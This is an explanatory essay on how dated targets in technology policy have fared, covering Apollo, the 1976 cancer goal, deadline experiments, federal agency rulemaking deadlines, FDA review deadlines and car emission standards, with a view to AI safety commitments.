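# Dated Targets in Technology Policy: Their Track Record and What It Suggests for AI Safety Commitments

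## What a dated target is and how to judge one

A dated target is a public goal or duty that someone must meet by a named date. Governments set dated targets for pollution, disease and weapons, treaty bodies write them into agreements, and companies announce them to customers and investors. In recent years AI developers have promised safety measures by particular dates, and governments have set dates for rules on AI. Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, would rather tie such measures to what a system can do than to a date. The choice depends partly on how well dates have worked in other fields, and most of that evidence is older than the AI debate.

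Dated targets are promises of five main kinds, and the kinds are quite different. A government that pledges lower emissions by 2030 promises a change in the world, while a committee that owes a report by June promises a document.

| Kind | What must happen by the date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Result to reach | Something measurable in the world changes | A country pledges to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a set percentage by 2030 |
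| Duty with a compliance date | Those bound by a rule must obey it | A treaty obliges states to destroy their chemical weapons by a fixed year |
| Delivery date | Someone produces a document, plan or rule | Health ministries agree to finish the text of a pandemic treaty by May 2024 |
| Switch-over date | Many parties change systems together | The computers on ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, adopt new communication rules on 1 January 1983 |
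| Expiry date | A rule or treaty ends unless the parties renew it | New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, runs out in February 2026 |

An expiry date is the odd one out, since it takes effect when everybody does nothing.

The outcomes of targets also fall into five classes. The people responsible may meet a target on time, meet it late, replace it with a later date, or drop it by letting the date pass without comment. When a target is met late, the slippage is the time between the promised date and completion. Events may also overtake a target, as when a state with a duty under a treaty ceases to exist.

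Spaceflight programs often replace one target date with another. In *'Apollo's Legacy'*, a 2019 Space.com interview, the space historian Roger Launius discussed Vice President Mike Pence's call to put Americans back on the Moon within five years. By March 2026 the projected landing had moved to 2028 (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Slippage has to be measured from the first date, because otherwise an agency could move its deadline a week before it fell due and claim to have been on time.

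### Hit rate and effect

The hit rate is the share of dated targets that are met on time. The effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the target. Anyone can calculate a hit rate from a list of targets and their outcomes, but the effect has to be estimated because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

An invented example shows how much a target's hit rate can differ from its effect. Twenty countries of equal size pledge to cut their emissions by 10% over ten years, when closures of old coal plants would have cut them by about 8% anyway. Eighteen succeed, a hit rate of 90%, and emissions end up 2% lower than they would have been. If the same countries had instead pledged to get emissions 30% below their expected path, perhaps only five would have succeeded, a hit rate of 25%. But if the other fifteen still got 6% below their path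 on average, the whole group would end up 12% below. The hard target would have less than a third of the hit rate and six times the effect, though news coverage would focus on the fifteen countries that missed it.

Countries might give up on a target they thought hopeless. The hit rate would then be low, and the target would have had no effect at all. The hit rate therefore does not show how much effect targets have.

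Political scientists have debated what high compliance with treaties shows. Scholars of the managerial school found that states mostly comply with their international agreements even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed failures on vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks more than bad faith, and concluded that punishment mattered little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and that most of the treaties they choose require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway.

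In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and in a rival district that kept its funding. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. A government or company that sets its own target, without negotiating with another party, is even freer to choose an easy one.

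To correct for this, Downs and colleagues proposed looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They offered two baselines for measuring depth, both of which they admitted were crude. One is the state of affairs at signing, and the other is the earlier trend carried forward. If a country's emissions were already falling by 1% a year and it pledges a 10% cut over a decade, the pledge is a real cut from the level at signing but almost no change from the trend. Someone who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can therefore reach either conclusion.

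### The Moon before 1970

Some dated targets are much better remembered than others, which also distorts the record. The best known is probably the one President John F. Kennedy put to Congress on 25 May 1961, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely "before this decade is out". Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, with five months to spare. Far fewer people remember that in May 1969 NASA officials named 1984 as the date for the first crewed mission to Mars, as Inside Science's *What Apollo Tells Us About the Next Moon Missions* (2019) recounts. A list of dated targets compiled from memory would include the Moon and leave out Mars, so its hit rate would be too high.

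Unlike most dated targets, the Moon goal has a decent baseline. Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, written for NASA's documentary history, describes what the agency had planned before Kennedy spoke. Its long-range plan of December 1959 placed a landing somewhere "beyond 1970", and the White House had not approved even that. President Eisenhower's advisers put the cost of a landing at $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the Apollo spacecraft programme. Eisenhower replied that he was not about to "hock his jewels", and his final budget proposal contained no money for Apollo. So without the 1961 decision, Americans would have reached the Moon after 1970, if they went at all, but how many years the decision saved is unknown.

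The choice of year also affected whether the target was met. In February 1961 a NASA working group concluded that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough and could take place between 1968 and 1971. After the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit that April, Kennedy asked for a space programme the United States could win, and NASA offered 1967 as the earliest possible attempt. James Webb, the head of NASA, then suggested that the president commit to the end of the decade instead, which gave his engineers two more years to deal with problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*. Had Kennedy announced 1967, the same landing would have been more than eighteen months late.

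Webb's slack did not make the target easy, and the support that came with the date, starting with money, matters at least as much. Congress raised NASA's budget by 89% in one year, and the agency's staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, when NASA took roughly 4.4% of the federal budget by the estimate in CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Apollo cost $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* attributes much of the programme's success to having money when it needed it, unlike most later NASA programmes, which fell behind schedule.

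Apollo also had authority behind it. The White House gave it the highest national priority in 1962, according to the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda* (1962). A single agency, NASA, was responsible for the result, though not quite from the start. A joint group from NASA and the Defense Department spent the second half of 1961 trying to agree on a family of rockets but deadlocked over liquid or solid fuel. NASA ran its own two-week study, chose the five-engine rocket that became the Saturn V, and went ahead. By October 1962, according to NASA, Webb could tell Kennedy the considerable cost of bringing the landing forward by six months or by twelve.

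None of this separates the effect of the date from the effect of the money. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and he might have spent heavily without naming a year. The current return to the Moon is a partial comparison. It also had a date, but Dreier expects it to cost about $105 billion up to its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. Too much else has changed in fifty years for this to prove anything, but it suggests that a date alone achieves rather little. According to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, thought in 1965 that the nation would never make another commitment like Apollo. If he was right, Apollo is a poor guide to the effect of the next dated target.

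### Cancer by 1976

Campaigners for cancer research drew the opposite lesson. On 9 December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a group around the philanthropist Mary Lasker, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* urging President Nixon to conquer cancer "by America's 200th birthday", in 1976. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who believed that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. A campaign memo, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, cited the atomic programme and the Moon landing as proof that a funded national goal succeeds, but it also acknowledged that cancer was "really a group of diseases" and that drugs could successfully treat only four or five minor forms.

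In the summer of 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976. The resolution expressed the "sense of the Congress" and was not binding. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) notes that no one in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society publicly called the date preposterous, and that scientists also kept quiet. Rettig wrote that everyone could benefit from the gesture but "none need accept responsibility for it".

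The 1976 target was one of those dropped without notice. A panel of 26 consultants appointed by the Senate reported in November 1970. It wanted an independent National Cancer Authority modelled on NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, as McKenzie (1971) explained to Congress in *Federal Support of Cancer Research*, but the mission it proposed was to conquer cancer "at the earliest possible time". Nixon moved further from a deadline in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, warning of a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". The act he signed in December 1971 left the programme with the director of the National Cancer Institute, under review by a President's Cancer Panel. The institute's planners then defined their goal as finding ways to reduce illness and death from cancer. By January 1975 the programme's director was writing of cancer's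 "ultimate conquest", in an article reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*.

Lack of money does not explain the failure. According to Rettig, the institute's appropriations rose from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $815 million in fiscal 1977. The panel had scheduled spending of $800 million to $1 billion a year by fiscal 1976, and Congress came close with $762 million.

The cancer programme lacked the knowledge it needed. NASA's engineers said in February 1961 that they needed no breakthrough to land on the Moon, but many medical scientists in 1971 thought the main obstacle to curing cancer was ignorance of the underlying biology. A committee that reviewed the institute's virus research in 1974 similarly concluded that scientists knew too little about how cancer worked to develop vaccines against it on the model of polio. Nor had anyone defined success. People could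 see whether a man had walked on the Moon and come home, but pathologists distinguish nearly a hundred varieties of cancer, and Congress had not said how many had to be conquered or what would count as conquering one.

If the 1976 date had an effect, it was probably on the budget. By McKenzie's figures, appropriations rose only from $176 million to $190 million between fiscal 1967 and 1970, so the later jump stands out. The campaigners had also asked for more money. Their advertisement included a coupon for readers to mail to the White House, requesting funds for cancer research in the 1971 budget. But the date was one slogan among several, Lasker had lobbyists and powerful friends in Congress, and cancer had become a political issue ahead of the presidential election. It is hard to see how anyone could separate the date's effect from these other influences.

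The medical results depend heavily on the starting point. When the crusade began, about one patient in three survived for five years after treatment. For people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, the five-year survival rate, adjusted for deaths from other causes, is 70%, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). Earlier diagnosis accounts for some of that gain, since a patient whose tumour is found sooner lives longer after diagnosis even if treatment changes nothing. Death rates avoid this problem, and EMJ's *Cancer Mortality Trends Reveal Record 70% Survival and Care Rates* reports a 34% fall in US cancer mortality since 1991. But the death rate peaked in 1991, when it was higher than in 1976, the year by which cancer was supposed to be gone. A count that began in 1971 would include two decades in which the rate rose overall. The resolution of 1970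 named neither a measure nor a starting year, so it can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

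## How a deadline changes behaviour

Legal deadlines are usually meant to make acting late cost more than acting on time, whereas the targets of reaching the Moon by the end of 1969 and curing cancer by 1976 carried no penalty for lateness. A party facing a legal deadline can compare c, the extra cost of acting on time instead of late, with the expected penalty, p × F. Here F is the penalty for lateness and p is the party's estimate of the chance that anyone will impose it. If p × F is greater than c, acting on time is cheaper.

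Suppose a law requires a chemical plant to install a leak detector by 1 January. Contractors are busy just before the date, so installing on time costs the owner $300,000 more than installing a year late. The fine for lateness is $2 million, but there are few inspectors, and the owner thinks there is a 10% chance of having to pay it. The expected fine is $200,000, so waiting is cheaper and the owner waits. The legislature could change that by raising the fine above $3 million, or the regulator could hire enough inspectors to raise the owner's estimate of the chance of a fine above 15%. If the legislature had announced the date two years earlier, the owner might have booked contractors in a quiet season for only $150,000 extra, and the original fine would have been enough.

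A bigger fine can weaken the incentive to comply, because officials may hesitate to impose one that would bankrupt a large employer, in which case p falls as F rises. An owner who has seen the regulator extend earlier deadlines will also assume a lower p. F does not have to be money. A public agency that misses a date pays no fine, but its managers may face a hostile hearing or a lawsuit.

The comparison leaves out procrastination, which economists usually describe with a number called β. People with this bias multiply every future burden and reward by β, a fraction below 1, when they weigh it against something today. For example, a student with a β of 0.7 might be able to do a dull piece of work with 10 units of effort today or 12 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 12 feels like 8.4, so she puts the work off, and she does the same each day until the last day allowed. An earlier deadline can help her by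 removing the later days. It cannot help someone without the bias, and may hurt them if they were sensibly waiting for a free afternoon.

### Experiments on students, proofreaders and bargainers

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In one, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers. One section of the class had to hand in a paper at the end of each third of the term. Students in the other section chose their own dates, but had to announce them in advance and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. Only 27% of them chose the last day for all three papers, although they gained nothing by naming earlier dates. Papers in that section averaged 85.67, compared with 88.76 in the section with fixed dates. Each rule applied to a whole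 section, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the two classes.

Ariely and Wertenbroch then paid 60 people to proofread three meaningless texts over three weeks, each with 100 planted errors. Everyone earned 10 cents per error found and lost $1 per day of delay. One group had a text due every seven days, another chose its own dates, and a third had everything due at the end. The people with weekly deadlines found the most errors, were late by the fewest days and earned the most, and those with only the final deadline did worst on all three measures. The weekly group also reported spending the most time on the task, 84 minutes against about 51 for the final-deadline group, and liked it least. Participants who chose roughly evenly spaced dates did nearly as well as those with imposed weekly deadlines, so the spacing seemed to matter more than who set the dates.

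The proofreading result has not held up. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the experiment with 124 participants and twice the pay and penalties. They found no statistically significant differences between the three groups in errors found, days late or money earned. An almost identical run with 120 people the year before gave the same result. Many participants also dropped out, and even the group with weekly deadlines handed in only 52% of the texts, whereas the original paper implied that everyone had finished.

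Ariely and Wertenbroch no longer had their instructions, so the replication may have differed from the original in ways that nobody can now check. One known difference is that Hyndman and Bisin moved the work onto computers to make it harder to cheat with spelling checkers. They also pointed out that many of the original participants should have lost money under the published pay rule, but Ariely recalled no such problem. The replication appeared in August 2026 in the same journal as the original paper.

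Two other experiments suggest that extra deadlines can make people less likely to finish a task. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students $15 for each of three long word lists they alphabetised within two weeks, and nothing for a list that missed its deadline. Students with only the final deadline completed 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those with evenly spaced deadlines and 36.8% for those who could set their own. Only the gap between 47.0% and 36.8% was statistically significant. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), whose work Hyndman and Bisin summarise, offered students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, compared with about 40% under weekly quotas.

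The word lists also suggest why. Completions jumped just before each intermediate date, and for the first two lists the students with imposed dates were level with the others or ahead at that point. But the others kept finishing lists afterwards and had overtaken them by the end. Many students began close to a deadline, made a mistake and had no time to try again. Bisin and Hyndman also used survey answers to identify likely procrastinators. These students put off a single task but kept pace with everyone else when they had three, so they were already managing on their own the problem that intermediate dates were meant to solve.

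All of these experiments gave every group a final deadline and tested the effect of interim milestones, which are earlier, smaller targets on the way to the final one. They therefore don't show whether a date is better than no date at all. The stakes were also small, and the participants were mostly students. Still, the results give little support to the common advice that breaking a long job into dated steps gets more of it done. The steps lead people to do some of the work earlier, but they also cause failures that a more flexible schedule would have avoided.

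Dates have a more reliable effect on negotiations. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) had pairs of people bargain under a time limit and found that agreements clustered in the last moments. This timing was much more consistent across versions of the experiment than the terms of the deals were. Similarly, in a sample of civil cases that Williams (1983) studied, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. The risk of waiting explains this quite well, because it is near zero while plenty of time remains but jumps at the deadline, when holding out any longer can lose the whole deal. A deadline of this kind mostly affects when people concede, and those who wait until the final minute may miss it.

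### Agencies under orders from Congress

The thousands of deadlines that the US Congress has set for federal agencies are the largest sample of deadlines outside the laboratory. Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. Congress usually knows less about the subject than the agency does, so it finds it easier to set a deadline for the rule than to dictate what the rule should contain.

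*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), the main study of the practice, found that deadlines generally make agencies act faster, but only modestly. Deadlines apply mostly to the more important rules and to a handful of agencies. Agencies working to a deadline are also more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual round of proposal and comment, and many courts excuse skipped steps when a statute has set a date. Gersen and O'Connell warn that agencies might come to use deadlines to avoid public comment. An agency with limited staff may also have to move people from work without a deadline to work with one, even when the work without a deadline matters more.

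US federal agencies have often missed deadlines set by Congress. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, covers 2,684 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014 that agencies had listed in the government's published agenda of rules and that had usable records. Agencies met 47.4% of them, even though Atherley counted an interim rule as equal to a final one. They met nearly 80% of just under 600 deadlines set by courts.

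The rate also varied widely from year to year. Agencies met more than 70% of the 188 statutory deadlines that fell in 2000, but under 35% of the 180 that fell in 2011, after the health-care and banking laws of 2010 had given them hundreds of complicated rules to write at once. In its 2015 release *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*, the R Street Institute named unrealistic dates and a lack of consequences as two of the strongest reasons. In terms of the inequality, c was too high and p × F too low. Research that Atherley cites found that an agency needs 500 to 600 days on average just to turn a proposed rule into a final one, yet Congress often demands the whole job within two years. When the agency is late, Congress is often the only party harmed, and in practice it cannot sue.

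Some rules never appear. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) traced what the Interior Department did with 390 statutes, passed between 1947 and 1987, that authorised it to make rules. About 40% of the authorisations led to a binding regulation. A rule was more likely to follow when Congress wrote "shall" instead of "may" or added tools such as a deadline, but in a fairly large minority of cases the department issued no rule even when directly commanded to. These figures cover one department and laws that are now decades old, but they suggest that Atherley's 47.4% makes agencies look better than they are. He could count only the deadlines that agencies had listed, and an agency that ignored a command might never have listed it.

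### Do courts cause the difference?

Judges don't set deadlines for a random selection of rules, so the gap between 47% and nearly 80% is weaker evidence than it looks that agencies obey judges and ignore Congress. More than 500 of the court-ordered deadlines applied to the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mostly in disputes over endangered species, clean air and clean water. Atherley's figures allow a rough comparison within the same agency.

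| Agency | Statutory deadlines met | Court-ordered deadlines met |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 47.4% of 2,684 | Nearly 80% of just under 600 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 64.5% of 312 | Nearly 90% |
| Interior Department | 63% of 99 | 81% of 244 (Fish and Wildlife Service) |
| Energy Department | About 40% of 118 | 92% of 13 (energy-efficiency office) |
| Commerce Department | 52% to 66%, depending on the presidential term | 46% of 26 (National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration) |

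Interior and the EPA also have the best records on statutory deadlines among the ten agencies with the most such deadlines. If they had met court-ordered dates at their ordinary rate of about 64%, the overall rate for court-ordered dates would have been well above 47% even if the court orders had no effect. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from which agencies end up in court. The EPA and Interior still met court-ordered dates at rates 18 to 25 percentage points higher than statutory ones. The Energy Department's difference is larger but is based on 13 dates. Commerce met court-ordered dates less often than statutory ones.

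Court-ordered deadlines may still have covered easier tasks, but the type of task, at least when sorted this roughly, explains little about whether agencies meet a deadline. Interior's court-ordered deadlines deal almost entirely with petitions to protect a particular species, and ruling on one petition is usually less work than writing a new body of rules. However, agencies met 50.6% of statutory deadlines for petitions, periodic reviews and similar tasks, only slightly more than the 46.0% they met for direct orders to write a rule.

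The dates themselves are probably easier. In July 1993 a chemical workers' union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, for an emergency limit on hexavalent chromium, a hazardous compound found in dyes and anti-corrosion coatings. OSHA refused, began work on an ordinary rule instead, and made little progress on it. The petitioners sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. In 2002, in a second suit, the same court ruled against OSHA and gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable, or an outside panel would set one. They agreed that OSHA would propose a rule by October 2004 and issue the final version by the end of February 2006, and OSHA met both dates.

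OSHA had done little for nearly a decade and then finished in just over three years, so the lawsuit almost certainly had an effect. But the agency had helped choose the dates, which members of Congress seldom allow, and it had years of earlier work to draw on. The court order raised p because a judge was monitoring the agency, and the negotiated timetable lowered c. Atherley's percentages do not show how much each contributed.

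Court orders can require much more than paperwork. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a 2018 ruling that upheld an order for the Energy Department to remove at least one ton of plutonium from South Carolina within two years. But a judge can act only after someone with the legal right to sue does so. Judges then weigh whether the delay was unreasonable, and they have no uniform standard for when to step in. The probability of enforcement, p, therefore stays close to zero for many missed deadlines.

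### Automatic defaults

Congress has sometimes avoided the need for a lawsuit by writing into the law a consequence that takes effect automatically if the date passes without action. American lawyers call this a hammer. It brings p close to 1 because no official has to decide to punish anyone.

The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 are the classic case. Congress wanted companies to stop burying untreated hazardous waste, so it ordered the EPA to decide, group by group, what treatment wastes needed before burial. Each group had a deadline, and if the EPA had set no standard by then, the law would ban burying that waste altogether. The first deadline, for solvents and dioxins, fell in November 1986, and the EPA issued its rule in time. The default was milder for two of the later groups, where companies could keep burying wastes without a standard under certain conditions. The EPA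 left a number of wastes in that position. The full ban was due at the end of the schedule, on 8 May 1990, and the EPA signed the last large rule that day.

Who would suffer from a missed deadline probably mattered as much as how certain the consequence was. Companies that bury waste normally have the most to gain from a slow regulator, because they can keep burying it while the regulator deliberates. Under the 1984 law, delay would have left them with a ban, so they had reason to want the rule finished. The EPA had a reason too, since it had little wish to halt disposal of wastes that no plant could yet treat.

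The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 had a gentler default. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until 8 November 1992 to issue final rules on nutrition labels. If the agency missed that date, its proposed rules would become final unchanged. The FDA and the Agriculture Department were still arguing over the labels when the date passed, so the proposals became final. President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute in December, and the FDA published its own final rules in January 1993, about two months late.

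The 1990 default failed in one sense, because the FDA missed its date. The threat was weak because the FDA had written the proposals itself and could accept them. But the public still had binding label rules on 8 November 1992, and the two-month delay was short compared with that of the chromium rule. A harsh default puts more pressure on people to finish, while a mild one produces an acceptable result if they don't. A legislature can also cancel a default it has written, and it has most reason to do so when the default is harsh enough to cause real damage, so even here p is not quite 1.

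Two laws are weak evidence for a general claim, and Congress probably wrote hammers into the laws it cared about most. The EPA might have worked quickly on hazardous waste even without a hammer, because Congress was watching closely.

### Drug reviews and the price of speed

A deadline may also make the work worse. Atherley cites studies that associate statutory deadlines with weaker regulatory analysis, as agencies cut corners to save time. Researchers have examined the problem most closely in drug approval, where mistakes can later injure patients.

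Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency commits to review times in return. The original goals were to finish 90% of standard reviews within 12 months, later cut to 10, and 90% of priority reviews within six. The FDA can meet these targets by either approving or refusing a drug. No one fines the agency for a late review, but the fees pay for many of its reviewers and expire every five years unless Congress renews them. The FDA could therefore lose a large part of its budget if it misses its targets. Reviews became much faster after 1992, though the money for extra staff must account for a good deal of that.

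Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals bunched in the two months before the FDA's review deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so a handful of cases can change the estimate substantially.

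FDA staff replied in the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the data contained errors and that the differences were no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. With so few withdrawals, a small number of wrong dates could matter. Carpenter's team stood by its conclusion.

A larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012), again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before their deadlines. This pattern fits rushed decisions better than difficult drugs. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and take longer over doubtful ones, so the drugs approved near a deadline might cause more problems even if there were no deadline. But in that case, drugs that took longer still and were approved after the deadline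 should cause at least as many problems.

None of this proves that the review deadlines did more harm than good, since patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late, and months of earlier treatment might be worth a few additional withdrawals. But in the 2012 analysis, evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts it consults on difficult drugs, suggested that the deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation and the agency's work on explaining a drug's risks.

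## Legal dates set ahead of the technology: cars and ozone

Some laws require products to meet a standard that nothing on the market yet meets. Economists call these laws technology-forcing. The legislature names the date from which new products must comply and sets a penalty heavy enough that companies should prefer inventing something to paying it. It usually lets companies choose what to invent. These deadlines are harder to meet than the ones Congress sets for agencies to write rules, because agencies that miss a deadline usually know how to write the rule but lack staff or time.

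The comparison between c and p × F is less reliable here than it was for the leak detector. Nobody knows c when the law passes, and the companies best placed to estimate it benefit from overestimating it. The value of p is also doubtful, because a regulator can fine one firm that fails to comply, but if the whole industry fails, the regulator has to choose between closing the industry and moving the date.

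California had an early success with a rule tied to a condition instead of a year. A 1960 state law required exhaust controls on new cars starting about a year after the state certified two working devices. The carmakers said they could not have controls ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, and by August the carmakers said they could equip their 1966 models. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of colluding to hold back pollution controls, and settled the case without a trial.

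### The American car standards of 1970

Congress was dissatisfied with the progress federal officials had made in the 1960s, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers. So it wrote the limits, deadlines and enforcement into the Clean Air Act of 1970. New cars from the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models, and those from 1976 also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, than 1971 models. A company risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold over the limit, more than most new cars cost. Equitable Growth (2016) considers the Act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history, and *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) uses it as a case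 study of what such laws need to work.

The act let carmakers apply for a single one-year extension. The head of the EPA could grant it only if he found that it served the public interest, that the company had tried in good faith, that the technology was not available, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not contradict the company. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, refused in May 1972. The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court ordered him to reconsider. The judges reasoned that a mistaken refusal could shut down a major manufacturer, a greater harm than the year of somewhat dirtier cars that would follow a mistaken extension. Ruckelshaus granted the extra year that April. In July the EPA also granted a one-year extension for the nitrogen oxides standard.

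Congress delayed the limits by another year in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. In 1975 the EPA put off the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits again because it feared that the new equipment would give off sulphuric acid. By August 1977 the companies were already building 1978 models that they could not legally sell, and Congress passed a new schedule within days. The government was never very likely to impose fines that could have bankrupted the carmakers.

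| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Model year in the 1970 act | Model year when the limit took full effect | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, or 1983 for engines with waivers | 6 to 8 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 to 1996 | 18 to 20 years |

All three targets count as met late, so the hit rate is zero. Yet most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe with a metal coating that helps leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn. Ruckelshaus had imposed interim limits for 1975 when he granted the extension, with tighter ones for California. The national limit on hydrocarbons fell from 3.0 grams per mile to 1.5 in one year. General Motors decided to fit converters across the country, partly because the converters let its engineers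 retune engines to use less fuel. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA also ordered larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, and they did.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. A converter has to add oxygen to unburned fuel and carbon monoxide but remove it from nitrogen oxides, and it can do both only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and petrol within a narrow range, which required an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the two-pollutant converter to 1975 and the three-pollutant converter to 1981, and credits the 1970 approach with both. By 1981 Congress had relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 grams per mile, and it restored the original 0.4 only in 1990.

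Japan copied the American nitrogen oxide limit, postponed it by two years, and enforced it from 1978, at least sixteen years before the United States did, which suggests the technology was not out of reach for that long. The comparison is rough because Japanese cars were smaller and the official test was different. The European Community did not in practice require converters on all new petrol cars until about 1992, and several companies that fitted them for American buyers kept selling cars without them in Europe. Europe's lag of about seventeen years is probably the best available measure of what the American law achieved.

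Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles now emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than new vehicles did when standards began in 1967, and that the standards caused most of the fall. They studied the standards as a whole, so their result does not show how much the choice of 1975 mattered.

Carmakers faced another dated order in the same years, and it was much less successful. The new federal highway safety agency told them to build cars by July 1973 that would protect people in the front seats without their having to do anything, such as fasten a belt. Airbags and automatic belts were the obvious ways to comply. After several postponements, a cancellation in 1981 and a defeat for the government in the Supreme Court, the requirement began to take effect with 1987 models. The agency had set the deadline itself and could change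 it without asking Congress.

### California's electric-car quotas

General Motors showed an electric prototype, the Impact, in January 1990. That September the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, required the largest carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. These had to make up 2% of new vehicle sales by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003 (*California Low Emission Vehicle Program*, a federal summary). In *Pushing New Technology into the Market*, McConnell and Leard (2021) call the rule technology-forcing because carmakers had not yet produced such vehicles.

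The Clean Air Act had let engineers use converters, new engines or anything else that worked, but California's zero-emission standard left them with batteries. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) points out that the parts of a battery car age at different speeds. The motor can outlast several batteries, and each replacement was a large expense for the owner or the manufacturer. Lead-acid batteries also limited range to well under 100 miles in ordinary driving.

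The Board dropped two of its three dates, openly and in advance, and weakened the third until little of it was left. In March 1996 it withdrew the 1998 and 2001 steps in exchange for promises from seven carmakers to put up to 3,750 battery cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide. It kept the 10% requirement for 2003 but let companies fill a growing share of the quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and a group of dealers sued, and in June 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule for its first two years. In 2003 the Board gave carmakers another way to comply, in which the industry would together build 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars by 2008.

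Battery cars passed 2% of new sales in California around 2017, 5% around 2019 and 10% in 2022, each nearly two decades after the rule's deadline. How much the rule contributed is disputed.

Early assessments were mostly unfavourable. In *Driving Emissions to Zero*, Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002) found that battery cars cost a great deal for each ton of pollution avoided and thought this unlikely to change soon, which proved right for the next few years. A Public Policy Institute of California study, announced in PPIC (2007), concluded that the programme had done little to make private companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars, and that its frequent changes sent industry uncertain signals. A company that had invested heavily to meet the 1998 quota would have been worse off than one that waited and lobbied.

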